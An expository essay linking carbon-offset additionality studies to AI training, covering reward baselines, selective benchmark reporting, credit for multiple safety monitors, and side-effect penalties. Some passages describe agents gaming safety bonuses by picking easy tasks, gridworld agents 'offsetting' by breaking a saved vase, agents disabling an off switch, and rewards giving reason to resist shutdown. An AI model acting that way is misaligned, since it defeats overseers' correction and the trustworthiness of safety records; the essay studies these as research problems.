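A credited wind farm counted as more profitable than an uncredited one only if both were in the same state and dated from the same year, and the credited farm was at least as large, at least as windy and at least as close to a grid connection. For example, a credited 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, dates from 2011. Ten miles away at Surajbari, a developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm that year without credits. The smaller farm had about 5% less expected power per megawatt and was three miles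 farther from the nearest substation.

Of 476 credited wind farms in India, 257 had at least one such comparison. Those 257 farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If regulated companies used all of those credits to pollute more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes.

The 52% is a lower bound. A credited farm might have been built anyway even if no uncredited neighbor was worse placed, and adding any missing uncredited farms to the data could only raise the count. But the bound holds only if the three measures rank the farms correctly. They might not if, for example, a developer with cheap loans or good political connections built on a poor site that no one else would use. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, and concluded that a hidden factor would need to match the board's decisions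 almost perfectly to overturn the result.

A lottery would have given fewer credits to these farms than the program did. Adverse selection may be part of the reason, since applying was expensive, but Calel and colleagues mainly blame the institutions. The Indian authorities wanted projects that contributed the most to sustainable development, so they favored large farms in good locations, and the CDM's board had little capacity to reject the projects they sent. Credit can therefore go to the wrong projects even when the applicants are a representative sample, if the people choosing among them reward quality instead of change.

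### Factories that were about to grow

In the same program, Chinese manufacturers sold offsets for recovering waste heat, switching fuels and improving efficiency. They forecast that these projects would cut emissions by about 20%. *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) found that, relative to similar firms that hadn't applied, emissions rose by 49% in four years at these firms and by 25% at firms that proposed projects but never won approval.

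*Paying to pollute* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, attributes about 70% of the 49% rise to selection. An efficiency project pays off if it is cheap or if the firm is about to expand, because a growing factory saves more fuel. The board tried to reject projects that would have been profitable anyway, and projects with higher stated returns were less likely to be approved. But the board couldn't see firms' growth plans, so it tended to reject projects that looked cheap and keep those that were worthwhile because the firm expected to grow.

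The projects themselves caused the other 30%, or about 14 percentage points. More efficient factories were cheaper to run, so their owners produced more. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat. An investment can therefore be additional, meaning the firm would not have made it without credits, and still not bring the expected emission cut.

The split between selection and growth is a model estimate and is not very stable. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024) attributed 40 points to selection and 9 to the projects. In that version, the difference between approved and rejected firms also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.104), although both groups clearly grew faster than firms that hadn't applied.

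In the 2024 model, tougher screening wouldn't have helped much. At almost any approval threshold, about 30% of credits went to firms that would have invested without them, because a stricter threshold discouraged those firms and the firms that needed credits in similar proportions. Around 44% of the firms that would have invested only with credits never applied.

Liu and Martin (2016) examined more than 600 industrial CDM projects in India and found that applicants were no more likely than similar firms to have falling emissions before they applied. This is evidence against the idea that firms sold reductions already under way. It doesn't rule out that firms already planning to cut emissions were more likely to apply, since past emissions may not reveal such plans.

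### Responses in a training batch

Adverse selection requires participants who have private information and can choose whether to take part. Neither condition holds for responses sampled during training. The developer picks the prompts, the algorithm samples the responses, and a grader scores all of them, so a response is never left out of the batch because its reward would be too low.

The developer can also find out what the model would have done before training by running a saved copy on the same prompt as many times as necessary. Aspelund and Russo could not observe what the winners in their auctions would have done without a contract, because the winners' land was under one. The saved copy has the usual weakness of a before-and-after baseline, but no one is withholding information from the developer.

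Most rewards can still go where the model needs to change least. Suppose a model refuses one harmful prompt 90% of the time and another 10%, and the developer samples ten responses to each. On average, ten of the twenty responses earn a reward, and nine of those are refusals of the first prompt. The result resembles the conservation auction, but it happens only because common behavior appears more often in a sample. The developer can detect the imbalance by counting refusals of each prompt and correct it by dropping the easy one, as some training methods do.

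An auction that induces honest bids would make little sense in reward design, because there is no hidden cost to uncover. Predicting where credit is likely to change behavior carries over better, and should be easier for prompts than for farms.

### Developers choosing what to report

Developers choose which test results to publish. They know how their models did on the tests they left out, and they may have compared versions with and without a particular safety method. Outsiders usually see only the finished model.

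*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks, or standard tests, that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. In 27 releases, the developer highlighted no benchmarks.

This shows that developers have a lot of choice, but not how they use it. A company that makes image models has good reason to report different tests from one that makes coding models. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the technical documents that cover more of the safety testing, and studied announcements and blog posts, where developers mostly advertise capabilities.

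Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, provides stronger evidence of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could privately test several versions, 27 in one case, and publish only the best score. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Selecting lucky results in this way is a different problem from selecting results that would have happened anyway.

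Developers seem to report individual scores mostly honestly. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with scores from its own runs of the models, and most matched closely. GPQA is only one test and doesn't measure safety, but the comparison suggests that outsiders should worry more about which results developers publish than about whether the numbers are false.

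Adverse selection in the landowners' sense would require that the results easiest to obtain are also the ones that safety work changed least. This is plausible, because a developer who wants to look careful can highlight a test that the model would pass without any safety training, especially if scores on that test rise with general ability. A hard test might need months of work and still produce an embarrassing score. None of these studies tests whether this selection happens, however. Doing so would require the unpublished results, as Aspelund and Russo needed the losing bids, along with scores for versions of the models without the safety work. Researchers could then check whether developers tend to publish the results that their safety work improved least.

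The same concern applies to programs that reward companies for investing in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it. Competition generally pushes these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't capture the full benefit. If this is right, a voluntary subsidy for the businesses would partly pay for safety work they would have done anyway, while a subsidy for the supplier would be more likely to change what it does. The analysis is theoretical, uses no data on real companies, and covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

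The simplest remedy is probably to stop letting developers choose what to report. Chen, Ryan and Xu recommend regulating all sources of emissions instead of paying volunteers, and the equivalent here is to give every developer the same tests and publish every result. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose randomized evaluations because developers often have private benchmarks that evaluators lack. Developers who can't predict a test have less opportunity to specialize in it. They still know more than the evaluator about what their models would have done without the safety work, but that knowledge is less useful to them when they can't choose what to report.

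Compulsory testing would not stop a grader from rewarding the wrong thing. A prize for the safest model could easily go to a developer whose model was already safe, for the same reason that India's authorities backed the best wind farms.

### Agents choosing their tasks

An AI agent that picks its own tasks may also meet both conditions. For example, it might have a queue of 100 jobs and earn a bonus for each one it finishes without breaking a safety rule. On 60 of the jobs, it would have had no reason to break a rule anyway. The other 40 need extra checks that take time. An agent seeking bonuses will start with the 60, and if the bonus is small, it may never do the rest. The developer would then see a perfect safety record but would have paid for no change in behavior.

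Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and it depends on the agent responding to the bonus. In Su's experiments, promises of reward written into the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Agents might respond more strongly if training had rewarded them for picking profitable tasks.

Even an agent that does respond may know little about its tasks that the developer can't find out. The developer can assign tasks at random, or run copies of the agent on tasks it skipped, and see how it behaves. This is much harder when a task involves real customers or money, because the developer can't repeat the same situation. The agent's knowledge of its tasks would then be private in much the same way as the landowner's.

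### Does passing a hard case settle the easy ones?

The wind-farm method suggests a shortcut for AI. If a model without safety training handles hard cases safely, it should handle easier ones too, so safety training deserves no credit for the easier ones.

A model doesn't always behave the same way, so the bound has to use rates. Let *q* be the share of hard cases that the model passes without safety training. If it would pass easy cases at least as often, training can have raised the pass rate on easy cases by at most 1 − *q*. Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests disguised as fiction without safety training, and 590 of 600 plain harmful requests with it. Without the training, it would have refused at least 480 of the 600, so at most 110 of the 590 refusals count as a net improvement.

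In an earlier version of the wind-farm paper, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021) list what the method needs: some activity that goes ahead without the subsidy, conditions that guarantee one project is better placed than another, and the data to check those conditions. The first two requirements are hard to meet for AI systems.

Calel and colleagues considered studying China but couldn't identify a single wind farm there without CDM support, so they had nothing to compare the credited farms with. Outsiders have a similar problem if a developer releases a model only after safety training. They could compare it with another company's model that hasn't had safety training, but that would be like comparing wind farms in different states and years.

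Harmful requests are also much harder to rank than wind farms. More wind means more power for every turbine, but no similar rule determines which requests are hard for a model to refuse. A model that reacts to alarming words might refuse an elaborate story about a bomb and then answer a plain question about which cleaning products make a poisonous gas. Disguised requests are considered hard partly because they get past models with safety training. For a model without that training, the disguise may make no difference or may even make refusal more likely. If the ranking is wrong, the 480 in the example is no longer a lower bound.

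A single success is also weaker evidence about an AI model than about a wind farm. Whoever paid for the Surajbari wind farm presumably expected a profit. But a model that refuses only 2% of hard requests will still refuse about 20 out of 1,000. Treating each of those refusals as proof that the model would refuse every easier request would make it look far safer than it is.

Developers rarely need the shortcut, because they can run the model without safety training on the easy cases and count how many it gets right. The shortcut would mainly help outsiders who have results for hard cases but can't run the model themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether it works. A fairly simple test would be to take a model available both with and without safety training, rank the requests by difficulty before looking at any answers, and check whether the version without safety training does better on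 the easier ones.

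## When subtracting a baseline changes what a model learns

A carbon program subtracts a baseline to decide how much to pay. A developer could do the same in training by rewarding a model for how much more safely it behaves than an earlier version would have. On average, this teaches the model the same thing as the full reward, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being rewarded. What the model learns can change if the baseline does depend on that response, or if the reward rule ignores responses that score below the baseline.

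### Why a fixed baseline cancels out

In policy-gradient training, the model samples a response *y* to a prompt, a grader gives it a reward *r*(*y*), and the algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction

*r*(*y*) × ∇log π(*y*).

Here π(*y*) is the probability of the response and ∇ is the rate of change as the parameters vary. The higher the reward, the more the update raises the probability of the sampled response.

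Now subtract a baseline *b* from the reward. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, set out the standard argument for why the average update stays the same. Since π(*y*) × ∇log π(*y*) equals ∇π(*y*), the baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(*y*) × *b* × ∇log π(*y*) = *b* × Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* × ∇(Σ π(*y*)) = *b* × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. We can move *b* outside the sum only if it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The baseline can still differ between prompts, and it can even be random if it is independent of the response once the prompt is fixed.

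Suppose a model responds safely to one harmful prompt with probability 0.9, and receives a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The probability is set by a logit, a raw score that makes the safe response more likely as it rises. Each unit of credit raises the logit by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the model samples the safe response, and lowers it by 0.9 when the model samples the unsafe one.

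| Baseline | Update after a safe response | Update after an unsafe response | Expected update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0 × −0.9 = 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −0.9 × −0.9 = 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | −0.1 × −0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The expected update is 0.09 in every row, but the noise differs. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 makes the update's standard deviation eight times what it is with no baseline, even though developers usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise. The best baseline here is 0.1, which removes the noise completely. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives the same value, one minus the probability of the better response, for a related algorithm. With two responses, subtracting the average reward is less noisy than using no baseline only while the safe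 response has a probability below two-thirds. A language model has far more possible responses, and Choi and colleagues describe the average as the standard, near-optimal choice in that setting.

### Crediting improvement over a frozen model

Suppose the 0.9 comes from a frozen copy of the model, saved before safety training. The developer credits each response with its improvement over that counterfactual, so a safe response earns 0.1 and an unsafe one earns −0.9. The expected update is still 0.09. Once training has raised the probability of a safe response to 0.95, the expected update is 0.0475 with or without the baseline. The best policy also stays the same, because subtracting the same constant from every policy's average reward doesn't change their ranking.

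Training responds to the gap between the rewards for safe and unsafe responses, and that gap is 1 whether or not the baseline is subtracted. Giving full reward for refusals the model would have given anyway is therefore not wasteful in the way that a subsidy wastes money on people who would have acted without it.

The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. If the developer mistakenly uses 0.5 instead of 0.9, every credit is 0.4 too high, but the expected update is still correct. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a similar result for teams of models. However, an error in the baseline directly affects any estimate of how much an agent contributed.

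In a carbon program, by contrast, the same error would change both the number of credits and which landowners sign up.

### When the baseline depends on the response

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, train agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. To find out what a decision was worth, they return to the moment before it, run both the chosen action and an alternative, and compare the final scores. They pick the alternative without looking at the chosen action. If the comparison score *B* did depend on the action *a* as well as the history *h*, the expected update would gain an extra term:

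−E[Σ *B*(*h*, *a*) × ∇log π(*a* | *h*)].

Their counterexample has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the comparison action is always the same as the chosen action, the difference in reward is always zero and the model learns nothing. The correct expected update is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the better action. For the harmful prompt above, this is again 0.09.

A developer could make a similar mistake by applying additionality to each response separately. Suppose the frozen copy gives a plain refusal 80% of the time, an oddly worded refusal 10% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time. To reward only what would not have happened anyway, the developer multiplies each safe response's reward by the chance that the copy would have responded differently. The plain refusal earns 0.2 and the odd one 0.9, so training pushes the model toward odd refusals, which are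 no safer than plain ones.

Choi and colleagues avoid the problem even though they predict the baseline partly from the model's internal activity while it responds. They sample two responses to each prompt and use the activity during one to predict the baseline for the other.

Sometimes a developer wants the baseline to depend on the action. For example, the agent that chooses among 100 jobs would behave safely on 60 of them without a bonus. If the developer subtracts from each job's bonus what the agent would have earned on that job anyway, those 60 jobs offer no bonus and the other 40 offer the full bonus. Choosing a job is an action, so this baseline changes the expected update. The developer intends this change because it gives the agent a reason to choose jobs where the bonus could change its behavior.

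### Paying for gains without charging for losses

Crediting is linear if the credit is always the reward minus the baseline, even when that difference is negative. A common nonlinear alternative credits gains and ignores losses, so the credit is that difference when it is positive and zero otherwise.

Under the gains-only rule, a safe response to the prompt above still earns 0.1, but an unsafe one earns 0 instead of −0.9. The expected update falls from 0.09 to 0.009. For a prompt that starts with a 10% chance of a safe response and a baseline of 0.1, it falls only from 0.09 to 0.081. The expected update is therefore nine times as large for the second prompt as for the first, whereas linear crediting makes the two equal. A developer might like this because it directs training toward prompts where the model is unsafe.

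Uneven results cause more trouble. Suppose a cautious answer always scores 0.8, while a riskier one scores 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6. With a baseline of 0.7:

| Rule | Average credit, cautious answer | Average credit, risky answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gains only | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Under the gains-only rule, the model learns to prefer the worse answer, because the rule rewards that answer's good outcomes without penalizing its bad ones. A noisy grader could have the same effect. The developer could instead apply the rule to the model's average score, but then a model below the baseline would get no reward for improving until its average passed the baseline.

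*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a gains-only rule for a team in which a planner assigns work to other agents. If a worker spoils an answer the team would otherwise have gotten right, the worker's credit is −1, but the planner's bonus for directing that worker is 0, the same as if the worker had made no difference. The planner also shares in the team's overall reward, so it still loses something when the answer is wrong.

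Such choices don't always matter in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several training rules on a one-billion-parameter model, including one that reinforces only above-average responses. The choice of rule made little difference to the model's accuracy on school math problems, though the runs lasted only 80 steps.

### Rewarding one member of a team

When several agents share one reward, a difference reward gives each agent credit for its own effect:

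*D*<sub>i</sub> = *R*(everyone's actions) − *R*(the same actions, with agent *i*'s replaced by a default).

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer's 2002 work and points out two drawbacks. Each agent needs its own counterfactual simulation, and someone has to choose the default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes how to avoid this choice by averaging over the actions the agent's current policy might take.

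The subtracted result doesn't depend on what agent *i* did, so a difference reward has the same expected update as the shared reward. But the difference reward can remove noise from the other agents' successes and failures.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with teams of nine agents, built from a small Llama model, that answered grade-school math problems. A router picked one of the nine answers at random, and only that answer earned a reward. Copies of the same agent started out identical and received the same rewards, but some learned from the shared reward and others from an estimate of the difference the agent made to the team. At the three learning rates in the preregistered test, the difference-reward copies did better in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of these rates, four of the ten shared-reward copies ended more than five percentage points below the untrained agent,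 while none of the difference-reward copies did.

When each signal used its best learning rate, the difference reward led by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20. The benefit also depends on team size. Before training, the difference reward was about 9% as noisy as the shared reward in teams of nine and 41% as noisy in teams of three. A separate experiment with three agents and related signals found no clear difference in learning.

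*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward for a pair of models, a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. The Thinker earns the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, so it earns nothing when the Solver didn't need help. In one set of experiments on four models, this reward scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than the shared reward on MATH500, a set of math problems. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model scored 45.0% instead of 57.5% on a math competition. The method also needed extra grading.

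Removing an agent measures the value of having it on the team, which may differ from the value of what it wrote. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore replace one message with another that the same agent might have written, then rerun everything after it. A two-agent team trained this way scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods. The rerun has to restore everything that affects later events. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) describes two situations that produce identical records, but the same action helps in one and hurts in the other because of something the records leave out.

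Over-crediting an agent by a constant amount doesn't change the expected update, but over-crediting it by an amount it can influence may. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, a router uses agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are correct and the reward goes to whichever agent the router picks, agent 1 earns 0.8 on average. Without agent 1, the team would have done just as well, and agent 2 would have earned that 0.8. When the router favors answers that look good, an agent can take more of this reward by making its answers look better, even if they aren't any better.

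Difference rewards can also fix a baseline that depends on the response. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies bonuses for varied answers. Group-relative training (GRPO) takes several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. With two responses, both earn the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the average cancels it. Gao and colleagues trained a model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. Under GRPO, it settled on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A difference reward, which credits each response for its effect on the group, reduced the error to 0.08.

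### Two monitors and one harmful act

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent, and either one would stop a harmful act on its own. The result is 1 if at least one of them stops the act. Without monitor A the result is still 1, because monitor B stops the act, so A's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. B also earns 0 by the same calculation. The result is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. If a developer removed both monitors because each had earned 0, neither would be there to stop the act.

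The opposite error occurs when both monitors are necessary. If one can only detect the act and the other can only block it, removing either lets the act through. Each earns 1, for a total of 2, although they stopped only one act.

If a second monitor catches only what the first already catches, its counterfactual credit is zero, which is the right value for a developer deciding whether to keep paying for it while keeping the first. Carbon offset programs treat landfill methane the same way, counting the reductions required by law first and then only what the credit adds. It is less obvious which of two monitors should be counted first, or whether pretraining or safety training should get the credit for a refusal that either would have produced.

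The usual reply is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. If A joins first, it raises the result from 0 to 1, and if it joins second, it adds nothing. Its average is one half, and so is B's, so the credit adds up to the one act they stopped. For *n* agents, with *v*(*S*) as the result that a group *S* would achieve, the value is

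φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out agent *i*.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the result for every possible group, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Twenty monitors form more than a million groups, while difference rewards need only one extra run per monitor. Sampling some of the orders takes less computation, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) considers even that impractical for teams of industrial size. *Who Deserves the Reward?* starts from the Shapley formula but replaces it with a single removal for each worker. This brings back the original problem, since two redundant workers would each get a contribution of zero, though they would still get the shared part of the reward.

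Shapley credit also depends on how many other monitors can stop the act. Adding a third such monitor cuts each one's credit from a half to a third. A company that runs one of two monitors could raise its share from a half to two-thirds by installing a second copy of its monitor.

Splitting the credit can also change what a monitor learns. If B always stops the act, A's choice never affects the result, so on average neither the shared reward nor the difference reward pushes A's behavior in either direction. Under the Shapley rule, A earns one half whenever it stops the act and nothing when it doesn't, so training keeps making A better at stopping it. That is useful if the developer wants a backup in case B fails, but the shared reward doesn't include that goal. Switching off each monitor at random during training would be more direct, because the shared reward would then include the value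 of a backup.

### Samples, scaling and unfamiliar prompts

The theorem describes the expected update, but training estimates it from a limited number of samples. With the 0.9 baseline in the first example, nine-tenths of the expected update comes from unsafe responses. Ten samples contain no unsafe response about 35% of the time, and their average update is then 0.01 instead of the expected 0.09. Without a baseline, the same ten samples would give 0.10.

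These differences can affect where training ends up. Chung and colleagues gave an algorithm three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy, one above the noise-minimizing value and one below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best option, but some with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7. A low baseline makes almost any sampled action look like a success, so the policy can commit to a mediocre one early. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports earlier suggestions that this effect matters more than noise reduction. Both papers study a variant called natural policy gradient on problems much simpler than training a language model, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for language models.

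A correct signal may do little in one update. Meng and colleagues compared two methods using the same starting model and replays. After a single update, their corrected credit had gained only 0.12 points more than the other method on one question-answering test (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.41). In full training runs, it led another method with access to replays by 4.19 points.

Besides subtracting a baseline, many versions of GRPO divide each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, this division changes the objective from the success rate *p* to roughly 2 arcsin √*p*. A small improvement then gets a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 10 for a prompt the model already handles safely 99% of the time and 2 for one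 it handles safely half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise finds extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts. A developer who used this method to reward additional safety could therefore give more weight to improvements on prompts that the model already handled safely almost every time.

With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can also change which answer is best. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events using scoring rules designed to make honest probabilities the best strategy. The division made the model overconfident, even though it picked the most likely outcome about as often as before. Ben-Gal and Tong found that the division could also reverse the benefit of a contribution signal. One signal that had been 27% less noisy than the shared reward became almost twice as noisy.

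The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside training. Davis and Recht point out that, for a flexible enough model, the plain success rate and the arcsine version are both maximized by getting every training prompt right. Two models could both do this and still respond differently to a harmful request that neither has seen.

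## Which default behavior to compare against

Crediting an agent for the difference it makes requires a default action or policy to represent what would have happened otherwise. Carbon programs can estimate what would have happened otherwise from matched control plots, but AI agents have no obvious equivalent. The default could be doing nothing, stopping halfway, or acting as an earlier version of the agent would have, and the same behavior can earn different credit under each.

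Research on side effects has dealt with this problem in simple settings. A side effect is damage an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody thought to mention it in the reward, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for a step as

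*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the surroundings after the action, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* falls from *s*′, and β sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, looks at every possible state and averages how much harder it has become to reach than it would be from the baseline.

### Three baselines and how they fail

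The simplest baseline is the starting state, the environment as it was when the agent began. Comparing against it penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. In a small simulated world called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But eating the sushi can't be undone, so the penalty goes up unless the agent takes the dish away. Agents trained with this baseline and relative reachability took the dish away, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

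The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and its score was close to 1. This baseline fails in a second world, Vase, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and keeps adding to the penalty. With five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. They call this "offsetting".

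The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the state the agent's earlier actions produced. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties worked in both worlds with this baseline. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase *onto* a belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing instead. The agent does nothing further in either simulation, and they penalize the difference between the two.

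The measure of deviation also matters. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability penalty covered only lost options. They did not disable it when the penalty covered both lost and gained options, but such a penalty also discourages useful changes.

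### When undoing is the right thing to do

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argued for going back to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door earns it nothing. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived, so comparing with that outcome gives the agent a reason to close the door.

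Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that undoing an action helps when the action was only a means to the task, like opening the door, and hurts when its effect was the reason for the task, like saving the vase from the belt. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either, and the inaction baseline encourages undoing both. One proposed fix is to use the inaction baseline but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no incentive to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward this large could outweigh later damage, and that many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to resist being shut down.

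Timing may help distinguish the cases. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest that an agent should usually reverse short-lived disturbances but leave alone old changes, which people may have made plans around. They propose comparing with inaction over a limited window. This seems sensible for doors but fails for the vase on the belt, which the agent puts back within a few steps.

### Doing nothing can be dangerous

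If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would therefore get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing with inaction from the start doesn't necessarily help, since the agent may have taken over from a human while the car was moving.

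Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. The second view is the right one for measuring additionality, since a counterfactual can be bad. But a driving agent that lets go of the wheel is a poor guide to what would have happened without the agent, because a person would probably have been driving instead.

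Comparison with inaction also fails where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, because almost anything the agent does leads to a world very different from the baseline. A strong penalty on that difference stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one may allow damage.

### Harm and benefit in symbols

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm relative to whatever default the user chooses. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. Let *ā* be the default action, *y*\* an outcome it might have produced, and *U* the value of the result to the person affected. Then

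harm = Σ<sub>y\*</sub> P(*y*\* under *ā*, given *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

benefit = Σ<sub>y\*</sub> P(*y*\* under *ā*, given *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) − *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*)}.

Harm includes only the cases in which the default would have turned out better, and benefit includes only those in which it would have turned out worse. On average, benefit minus harm equals the action's expected value minus the default's.

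Their example is a disease from which half of patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. Count a recovery as 1 and a death as 0, and take no treatment as the default:

| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
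|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.3 |

One patient in ten would have lived without treatment 2 and dies because of it. The net column doesn't show this. Similarly, safety training can produce a net gain of 20 refusals while making a model worse on 50 requests.

To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the value of the outcome. With λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7. They also applied this method to a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data on how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

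Expected harm and benefit depend on the default. If doctors normally give treatment 1, giving nothing has an expected harm of 0.3. The harm from treatment 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.16, because 80% of patients would have recovered with treatment 1 and a fifth of those are allergic to treatment 2. Its benefit falls to 0.16, so its net effect is zero.

The same kind of comparison can use an AI system's own beliefs about the consequences of its decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm a system expects from a decision relative to a default decision, and argues that outsiders can infer this expected harm only approximately from the system's behavior.

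### An objection to default actions

Under this definition the default action is never harmful, because comparing it with itself always gives zero. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that this is a mistake. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. They argue that the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but under the definition there is no harm if following the guidelines is the default.

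Beckers and colleagues instead use a default *utility*, the level of well-being that the affected person could reasonably expect. An action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level and some alternative would have caused a better outcome. Their test of causation is broader than a simple comparison with the alternative, so an action can still count as the cause even if a backup would have produced the same outcome. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one.

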